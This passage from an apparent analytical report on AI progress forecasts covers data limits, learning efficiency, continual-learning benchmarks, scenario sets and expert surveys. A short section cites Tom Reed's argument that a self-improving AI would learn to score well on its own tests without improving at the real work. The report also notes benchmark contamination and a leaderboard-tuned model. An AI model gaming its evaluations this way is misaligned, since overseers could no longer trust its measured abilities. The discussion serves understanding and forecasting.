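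At that rate of growth, ten times as much text would last only 2.3 years longer. Epoch thinks images, audio and video could expand the supply tenfold or more, but a tenfold expansion would likewise add only 2.3 years. It's also uncertain how much this data would improve the abilities that customers pay for.

Companies can also commission new material from experts. This could never match the web in volume, but reasoning training doesn't require that much human-written text. During training, DeepSeek-R1 generated about two trillion tokens of attempted solutions from tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems. Epoch expects difficult problems with checkable answers to become especially valuable, though experts may struggle to write enough varied ones.

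### When machine-written text helps

Machine-written text is plentiful, but much of it adds nothing when used to train a new model. *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate that AI services process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. If one token in nine is output, then every three months the models produce more than four times the high estimate of all public human text.

Training on text written by models can do harm. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model writes a million documents that include the fact at the same rate on average. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, and a successor trained only on those documents can't recover it. Over several generations of models, rare knowledge disappears and errors accumulate, which researchers call model collapse. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the original human text in the training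 data. But a model's own writing reflects what it has already learned, so training on more of it may not add new abilities.

Checking a model's output adds new information. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, the chance of at least one correct solution in 100 attempts is 99.4%. If a computer can identify the correct solutions, the next model can train on those, which are better than the earlier model's typical output.

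Synthetic data quickly becomes less useful when the grader is unreliable. If a grader accepts 99% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and one attempt in 20 is correct, 49% of the accepted answers are wrong. Synthetic data therefore works best in mathematics and programming, where automatic checks are almost perfect, but it helps somewhat elsewhere. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it, and AI can sometimes judge a business strategy that it couldn't have devised. 80,000 Hours says that reasoning training largely solves the data bottleneck, which is convincing for checkable work but unproven for the rest.

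If data became the limiting input, companies would probably shift spending from chips to the people who write and grade training material. Compute currently makes up about half the cost of developing a leading model, and its share has seemed likely to rise. If that share fell and chip rental prices eased, this would be an early sign of a data shortage, appearing before the "data wall" in CFG's Plateau scenario stopped progress.

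### Outcomes between AGI and a slowdown

The essay allows for more futures than AGI by 2030 or a slowdown. It gives about 40% to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within a few years. Another 30% goes to a medium scenario, in which progress starts to slow around 2029 but AI still automates coding in the early 2030s. AGI might follow a year later, or after three to ten years of slower progress. The remaining 30% includes a long scenario, in which AI masters clearly defined tasks but remains a tool for decades. The essay says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so they give little reason to favor one scenario over another.

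A slowdown could also be temporary. TSMC invested only $150 billion in the last five years, and AI companies with trillions in revenue could pay for far more factories. If that revenue arrived only in 2029, the new chips would come after growth had slowed, and progress could pick up again in the 2030s. An invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories there, suddenly leaving companies to rely on the chips they already had. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030.

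## Whether AI can learn from little data: the learning-efficiency dispute

More chips and data would matter less if AI learned more from each example. Learning efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how much skill a system gains from a given number of examples or attempts. Continual learning means gaining lasting new skills from experience after a model's release. An AI that replaced an employee would need both, because a job offers few chances to practise. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman estimated that reinforcement learning gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt, namely whether it succeeded. One agent working on month-long projects would collect about one bit a month.

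An AI system can store what it learns in the model's parameters or in external notes and files that it reads later. Changing the parameters risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new lessons overwrite old ones. Researchers identified this problem in 1989. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which describes a test of agents in office work, current products such as OpenAI's Codex rely on stored memories and procedures.

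### People and machines compared

| Skill | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 to 100 hours of practice | Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's about 10 billion under supervision |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Competitive in well under a year of play | About 18 years of recorded human games, then about 13,300 years of play against copies of itself |
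| Language | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens of trillions of tokens or more |

The language figures come from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, and imply a gap of at least 50,000-fold.

The StarCraft figures describe AlphaStar, a DeepMind system. As Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it first learned to imitate recorded human games. Copies of it then played one another for 44 days, after which it ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Imitation alone had put it above 84%, so most of the practice went into improving from good amateur to expert. AlphaStar also depended heavily on human knowledge. In a simplified version of the experiment, an agent that had seen no human games scored below the easiest opponent built into the game.

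### What people already know

Self-driving cars have had far more practice than a learner driver, but how much more depends mostly on what counts as practice. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for eight million hours, which is 400,000 times as long as 20 hours of driving lessons. But a 16-year-old learner has also spent roughly 90,000 waking hours watching objects move and people behave. If those hours are added to the lessons, the ratio is about 90 for Waymo and 4,400 for Tesla. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its total at least tenfold.

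The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of prior knowledge. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple platform game, such as by disguising objects and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original game in less than two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers hid the main object cues together. Most such changes barely affected a learning program on a similar game, because it had started without any information about ladders or monsters. Much of the human advantage in that game therefore came from prior knowledge rather than faster learning.

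But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Patel points out that an experienced coder doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language, whereas even a model that has read most of the internet needs large numbers of expert examples for each new skill. A lifetime of sights and sounds doesn't account for the difference either, since people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

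The brain's size may explain part of it. It has about 100 trillion connections, compared with perhaps five trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger networks need less data. In a standard scaling law, a language model's error depends on its number of parameters, N, and its amount of data, D:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. For a model that makes the best use of its compute, A/N^a and B/D^b are about equal. An infinitely large model would reduce A/N^a to zero, so B/D^b could double without raising the error. With b at about 0.28, as in the best-known fit, D could fall by a factor of 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 12. Patel gives about 10. By this formula, making current models larger would close only a small part of a gap in the thousands.

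In the comments on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that a fairer comparison would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours in a car. Byrnes argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because companies would have taken such an easy route if it existed. The post gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. That is still hundreds of times as much driving as a learner gets, though the program would start without a learner's years of earlier experience.

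### Patel's dilemma

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses this gap to judge how soon AI could replace most workers. AI companies pay for training environments, which are practice versions of tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Patel argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI isn't about to replace most workers.

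One of his examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that companies could easily train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job contains many small tasks like this, which change from day to day. People are valuable because they can learn such tasks from an explanation or a little experience, without a training pipeline for each one.

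Some of Patel's opponents expect companies to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve on-the-job learning. Patel answers that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so the companies' purchases suggest they expect models to keep generalising poorly. The purchases are weak evidence of that, because a company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want to sell a spreadsheet agent now.

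The dilemma also leaves out AI that learns inefficiently but is still worth training. Patel accepts this possibility in his later essay, at least for common tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that teaching a model a skill costs $10 million. Training adds one cent to each use if customers use the skill a billion times, but $1,000 if only one laboratory needs it and uses it 10,000 times. So inefficient learning protects rare and local work from automation much more than it protects common work.

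Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought a human-level version could take another 5 to 10 years. He predicted that by 2030 the companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, after significant progress on continual learning but without having automated all knowledge work. Their revenue was already approaching that level in autumn 2026, although their models still learned little after release. Common tasks may therefore support more growth than the dilemma suggests.

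### Skills that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even a very efficient learner would lack the information it needs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to get better at its own tests without getting better at the work those tests are meant to represent.

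The argument's premise is that models become good at what they practise, which would explain why they can pass a bar exam but lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says one engineer builds each environment in a week to fix one observed failure.

AI companies have little training data for most skills. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. The internet has plenty of advice on closing an investment deal or running a company, but few records of each step and its result. Reed compares learning from this advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

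Better learning efficiency can't supply information that the data doesn't contain. Suppose a model has to pick which of eight drone designs works best on the front line, and its data contains no information about that. However efficiently it learns, it has a one in eight chance of being right.

Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap. A simulator needs a reliable way to judge success, and existing tests are imperfect even in software, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will react to a new product. AI companies would therefore have to put their models to work throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of it themselves, for example by hiring factory workers to wear cameras.

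This argument is most convincing for skills that depend on other people's reactions. It is much less so where logic settles the answer, as with the mathematical proofs of 2026, which required no new data about the world. Having no data is also an extreme case. A manual or a customer complaint carries some information about how to do a job, and the question is how much a model can learn from it.

### A worked illustration

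Suppose a model needs a million attempts to learn to run advertising campaigns, but an AI company has records of only 10,000.

| Change | Attempts available | Attempts needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times too few |
| Supply grows 100-fold | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Enough |
| Efficiency improves 100-fold | 10,000 | 10,000 | Enough |
| Each improves tenfold | 100,000 | 100,000 | Enough |
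| Each improves 100-fold, but the records leave out sales | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | The model still can't learn which campaigns sell |

If supply tripled and efficiency doubled every year, the shortage would shrink sixfold a year and disappear in about two years and seven months. No amount of either would help in the last row, where the company would have to start recording sales, which might take a week or be impossible. Patel's barrier should fall gradually as efficiency improves, whereas Reed's could fall suddenly in one field and remain in another.

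### Transfer beyond checkable tasks

The number of attempts needed would also fall if skills carried over from one kind of task to another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by giving copies of one small language model different kinds of reinforcement learning. Each copy trained on 5,000 questions or requests, with the same settings. Either an automatic checker compared the copy's final answers with the correct ones, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored its whole responses. The table gives scores in per cent.

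| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, automatic checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

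Training on mathematics with an automatic checker improved programming as much as training on conversation did, and improved conversation 45% as much. This transfer of skills counts against the strongest form of Reed's first claim. But the transfer was limited, since another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3% in conversation. Training on conversation also improved mathematics, almost as much as training on mathematics did.

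The experiment is only limited evidence about leading models. Its model had four billion parameters and had hardly learned to hold a conversation beforehand, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in a suitable form. Another AI judged the conversations, and writing a good reply is a much smaller task than making a good business decision. And the reward model learned what people like from human judgements, as Reed would expect.

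Researchers at AI companies disagree about how far such transfer goes. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. But when Patel asked what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036, Millidge said it might be that AI failed to generalise and continual learning also remained unsolved.

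### Notes and long contexts as memory

A model can learn a project's conventions from documents in its context window without any change to its parameters. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* objects that everything learned this way is lost when the conversation ends. Saved notes avoid this loss if the model uses them when they are relevant. *When Memories Get Good* says that newer models bring up irrelevant notes less often than earlier models did, and predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

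Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents learn from experience in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so the agent has to discard some of what it has learned. They run each system with and without its earlier experience and calculate:

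gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the context window, gained 25.4%. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would need to reach about 55 for such a gain. Most of the special memory systems did worse. One that maintained a "playbook" of lessons cost twice as much per run and gained only 8.6%. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback revealed them. They learned quickly in sales forecasting but hardly at all from medical studies with misleading correlations.

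No system could gain 100%, because even a perfect learner has no experience to use on its first problem. The researchers tested models from spring 2026 or earlier, on series of at most 90 problems, and didn't include methods that change the models' parameters. The results still count against the view that better note-taking has already solved continual learning.

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary employment. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels, and an agent has to pass each level to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try at each level, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of levels and all five levels in 23.3% of tasks. Feedback and a second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

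The 47.7% understates how often the agent passes the levels it attempts, because an agent that fails the first level gets no credit for the other four. If an agent passed each level it reached 75% of the time, it would complete all five in about 24% of tasks and 46% of levels overall, close to the actual results. The scores are therefore consistent with an agent that passes most levels it reaches and gets neither better nor worse as it goes. They don't separate learning from ability, whereas Asawa and colleagues did so by also running each system without its experience.

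### Practice in simulation and at work

Simulation has greatly reduced the need for real practice in games. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, a program that learned a model of the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside that model and learned to collect diamonds without playing the real game. Earlier programs used 100 times as much data and did worse.

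EfficientZero V2, which also plans with a learned model, played each of 26 Atari games for about two hours. It beat a human reference score on 15 of them, but did very badly on some where rewards were rare. On Private Eye it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. Both programs replace real experience with extra computation, so higher learning efficiency might add to the demand for scarce chips.

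These games have fixed rules that a program can learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from real experience. Their argument supports Reed's view of jobs that involve people and institutions, though a simulator could still teach the routine parts of those jobs.

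Reed agrees that deployment can produce the missing data. One reader of Patel's December essay proposed treating all of a company's agents as a single learner. If AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but 10,000 copies collect it at once, the group learns ten times faster than a person. The reader admitted that this fails for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

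Slow feedback is another limit. If a decision takes a year to prove right or wrong, 10,000 copies can produce 10,000 results, but none of them can learn from those results until the year ends. Patel also expects diminishing returns, since the millionth consulting agent is unlikely to see much that the others missed. Newman adds that companies would have to combine what an accounting agent and a therapy agent had learned without damaging either skill or revealing clients' secrets. These problems would slow shared learning without preventing it, and a company with many customers would have an advantage over one that used its models only internally.

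### Four futures and their early signs

Data may be scarce or ample, and learning efficiency may be low or high, which gives four possible futures. Data here means records of attempts at a particular kind of work, including how they turned out.

| Data | Efficiency | Future | Early indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Low | AI keeps improving at mathematics and code but little elsewhere | Successive models gain on checkable tasks while scores from human judges stay flat |
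| Ample | Low | Companies automate common tasks one at a time, and people keep rare and local ones | New abilities follow purchases of expert data in the same field, with little change in neighbouring fields |
| Scarce | High | AI learns a job in weeks, but only where people let it work | Agents improve markedly over their first months at a firm, but start almost from nothing in a new kind of job |
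| Ample | High | AI takes over most kinds of work quickly | Models master jobs for which nobody built training environments, while spending on such environments falls |

In December 2026, most evidence suggested that AI learned inefficiently from data. Data suppliers were earning billions of dollars a year from expert examples and training environments, and agents in tests improved only moderately with experience. Data was ample in software but scarce in robotics, where Patel reports that millions of hours of demonstrations still weren't enough for complex, open-ended tasks. The futures can therefore coexist for some time in different kinds of work.

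Some of these signs are ambiguous on their own. Spending on training environments would also fall if AI companies ran short of money, so a fall suggests high efficiency only if abilities keep spreading. An agent might improve at a firm because its developer released a better model, so observers need to compare it with a fresh copy of the same model. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes this kind of comparison over five series of 100 tasks, with agents that write and revise their own skills. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether agents carry lessons from one machine-learning experiment to the next. A large gain on this test would be especially informative, because an AI that learned research on the job could help improve learning efficiency.

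Highly efficient learning might arrive with little warning. One reader of *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became central to training every leading model within one year, 2025. If a method for efficient learning spread as fast, all the leading models would use it about a year after the first convincing result.

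## How the cases compare, how reliable they are and how they can guide decisions

Forecasters who agree on what happened in 2026 can still expect very different futures because they disagree about which barrier will matter most. Newman looks for breakthroughs, 80,000 Hours for limits on chips and money, and Patel for better learning from few examples. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Paths | Period | Deciding barrier | Main indicators | Probabilities | Can events score it? |
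|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman | 2 | To 2035 | Scarce data, too few breakthroughs | Nine signs, from reasoning to capital spending | None | Partly, as "breakthrough" has no definition |
| OECD | 4 | To mid-2030 | Returns on compute, data and reasoning training | Time horizon, nine scales of ability | None | Yes, on the time horizon |
| Government Office for Science | 5, on 3 trajectories | To 2030 | Compute, data, limits of current designs | Left to policy teams | None | Statement by statement |
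| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 2 endings each | Late 2020s | The data wall, among nine factors | Training compute, RE-Bench | None | Statement by statement |
| *AI 2027* | 1, with 2 endings | To 2030 | Research judgement | Benchmarks, revenue, compute | None for the story | Yes, as a pace |
| AI Futures Project's model | Many simulated futures | Open-ended | Ideas getting harder to find | Time horizon, coding uplift, revenue | Yes | Yes, as the dates pass |
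| 80,000 Hours | 3 | 2030s and beyond | Chips, power, money and staff | Growth in compute | 40%, 30%, 30% | Weakly |
| Patel and Reed | 4 combinations | No common date | Learning efficiency, missing records | Transfer of skills, gains from experience | None | One field at a time |

The cases that give the most dates are the easiest to grade. The AI Futures Project could calculate that events were moving at about 0.65 times the pace of *AI 2027*, whereas the British and European sets of scenarios cover so many outcomes that events can disprove individual statements in them but not a whole set. Planners also need probabilities to weigh the cost of preparing for a scenario against its likelihood, but most of these forecasters decline to estimate them.

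Several of the cases also rely on the same evidence, METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project considers "the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation" despite its flaws. If METR's tasks don't represent real work well, both the comparison with the OECD's trajectories and the model's dates will probably be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement that software progress was fast in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent findings would be.

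### How other forecasts have fared

Since 2018, the annual State of AI Report (2026) has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. Of the 69 graded, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The writers grade their own predictions, so the partial verdicts are somewhat suspect. Half of the predictions made in 2025 were judged partly right, compared with 8 of the 59 before.

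A success rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand. Thirty-three successes would be remarkable if each event had a 20% chance, since we would expect about 14, but ordinary if each had a 50% chance. The writers say most of their predictions concern unlikely events, but they don't give probabilities.

Many of the failed predictions described events that happened later than forecast. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that took longer. Predictions about companies and products did best, at 75% with half credit, while geopolitics and investment scored 38%. Those two topics had only four graded predictions each, so changing one verdict could move either score by 25 points.

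Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, looked further ahead and predicted AGI by 2027. Readers published detailed scorecards in March 2026 and around June 2026. The later scorecard listed three of eight predictions as on track: models outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, growth in effective compute, and capital spending, which had exceeded the essay's figures. It listed the prediction that open models would fade as wrong, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leaders. The other four, including AGI by 2027 and a US government AI project, were unresolved or too early to grade.

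The March scorecard lists a different prediction as the worst miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate at the time was $60 billion. The leading companies together reached about $100 billion that autumn, so by October the miss looked like a short delay. The two scorecards aren't fully independent, since Claude did most of the grading for one and much of the research for the other. As with *AI 2027*, the disputed step, in which AI does the research itself, is still untested.

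Forecasts with stated probabilities give a better test of skill. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models actually reached. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on other subjects, had assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters' skill on other subjects did not prevent this.

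Later forecasts were closer to what happened. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. But accuracy over one year may be weak evidence of who is right in the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that, in the same survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Some respondents expected the same benchmark scores and disagreed only about what the scores would mean.

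### An expert panel on slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel about the future of AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the results from the panel's first 339 experts. One question offered three scenarios for what AI could do at reasonable cost at the end of 2030, not how widely people would use it.

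| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Tasks that take a person five days | Better than any human engineer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Partly autonomous laboratories | Years of research in days or weeks |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | High-quality novels | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
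| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Find their way around homes and do basic tasks | Nearly all household and industrial tasks, faster than people |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of its panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. It first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out this error.

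Two experts can expect the same share of the panel to choose "rapid" but disagree about whether it could win the vote. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will lose. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most resembles the rapid scenario. One of the survey's designers still defended reading each share as the probability that the scenario will be the best match, arguing that a crowd's later judgement is a practical way to settle a vague question.

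Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, and that the lack of a slower option might bias answers towards faster progress. The designer replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked people how likely the same scenarios were. Its *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that 69 economists gave moderate progress a 47% probability and rapid progress 14% on average, leaving 39% for slow progress. AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 62%, the public 59% and superforecasters 55%. The responses date from October 2025 to February 2026, so most respondents hadn't seen the models released in spring 2026.

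By November 2026, METR's 50% time horizon had reached about a working week, which matches the five-day coding tasks in the moderate scenario for 2030. However, the panel counts an ability only if AI is about as reliable as a professional, and succeeding half the time falls well short of that. Robots were also much further behind. In 2030, panelists may have to choose a single scenario even if progress has been rapid in mathematics, moderate in software and slow in housework.

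The panel's forecasts show how quickly such estimates become outdated. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. This happened in 2026. Spreading that 60% evenly over the period gives about an 8% chance of success by the end of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an even faster case. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter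 than 50% horizons, the longest 80% horizon was at or near eight hours by November.

These surprises had only a modest effect on longer-range views. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, a median year of 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, far below what Metaculus users expected. But the definition is demanding, because the AI has to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

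### Two swings of opinion in eighteen months

At the start of 2025, Metaculus users expected strong AGI in July 2031, but a year later their forecast was November 2033. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, traces the change to a few signals. OpenAI's first reasoning models had raised hopes that training on mathematics and code would make AI better at everything. But the models were still poor at tasks like booking a flight or organising an event, and analysts concluded that more than two-thirds of the gains came from letting models think for longer, which is expensive to repeat.

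Opinion had already begun to shift again when Wiblin published this explanation. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he compared them to an "alien tool". *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, published in July, also withdraws much of the argument about cost, because Redwood Research had found that AI was still completing METR's tasks at about 3% of the cost of using a person. Wiblin's own forecast date moved closer by about a year.

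The Epoch Capabilities Index didn't swing in this way. From September 2024 to July 2026, it rose two to three times as fast as it had before, with no slump in late 2025. GPT-5, which many people saw as a failure, scored in line with the existing trend. A forecaster who had written down in advance what the next model would score under each scenario would have had little reason to change their forecast when GPT-5 was released.

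Some of the July conclusions didn't last long either. Wiblin noted that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had expected hadn't come, but OpenAI's proof about fluid flow followed two months later. He also thought Anthropic's progress had returned to its old pace, but METR's later evidence contradicted this.

### What weakens an indicator

An indicator stops being useful when nearly every model does well on it, because a high score then appears on every trajectory and can't distinguish between them. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years, but GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading models then clustered in the high 80s.

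Developers can also raise a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released.

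Gaming makes even a good sign less informative. If a sign has an 80% chance of appearing on a fast path and a 20% chance on a slow one, seeing it raises the probability of the fast path from 50% to 80%. If gaming would produce the sign in 30% of the cases where it would otherwise be absent, the sign appears 86% of the time on the fast path and 44% on the slow one, and seeing it raises the probability of the fast path from 50% to only 66%.

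Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-defined professional tasks, the best models beat people about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer over Claude Fable 5's in less than 5% of comparisons, although these graders were AIs instead of people. But an AI agent managing a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail too, but the test scores didn't predict mistakes like these.

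People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a forecast came true, because they define the event differently. In spring 2026, the expert panel gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released them. A government planning for such restrictions would probably have counted the order as one.

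Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, then became a target that chipmakers believed they had to meet. Sarma and colleagues expect AI forecasts to work similarly, since optimistic ones attract money and talent. They rate capital investment among the most robust signals, because investors risk their own money. But if investors have read the same scenarios, their spending partly reflects the forecast instead of confirming it. A warning can have the opposite effect if people act on it and prevent what it predicted, which makes it look wrong.

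The most serious problem in late 2026 was that outsiders couldn't see the best models. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each had models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

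If internal models were six months ahead of public ones (an invented figure) and time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a public time horizon of 40 hours would mean an internal one of about 127 hours. If companies then stopped releasing their best models, the public trend would flatten, and progress would appear to outsiders to have stalled when it was fastest inside the companies.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies track how much of their own research AI has automated and record the figures in a standard format, so that they could share them later. The researchers admit that no company wants to be the first to share, because the figures could help competitors or attract regulators. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside access is possible, but also that the company can redact most of the evidence.

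### Why capability may not foretell social effects

A government might not be able to predict what will happen to jobs or incomes even with a perfect measure of AI's capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, so the best-measured abilities may be a poor guide to the rest.

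In a survey of economists, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would come. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% overall, with an 80% interval of 1% to 7% for the rapid scenario. An economic planner who learned that progress was rapid would therefore still face most of the original uncertainty.

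Some effects of AI need much less organisational change. A criminal can use a model to find software flaws without reorganising a company, so in security the delay between a new ability and harm may be short. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and a government can strengthen it without first settling how fast AI will improve.

### Forecasts as scenarios to plan for

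In RAND's advice, Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat early AGI as military planners treat a possible conflict over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that conflict without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as building technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems.

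Separate forecasts for each scenario can show which measures are worth taking in all of them. In 2025, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime. The median expert on the panel expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Losses more than double in both cases, so better defences are worth having either way, though how much to spend depends on the scenario. The estimated risk of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 varies far more, from 0.08% if progress is slow to 1% if it is rapid.

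RAND also wants forecasts to show how a decision would change the outcome. The economists' survey did this for several policies. In the rapid scenario, economists expected a retraining programme to raise labour force participation by one percentage point in 2030, or about 2.8 million people. They gave it only a 10% chance of being adopted.

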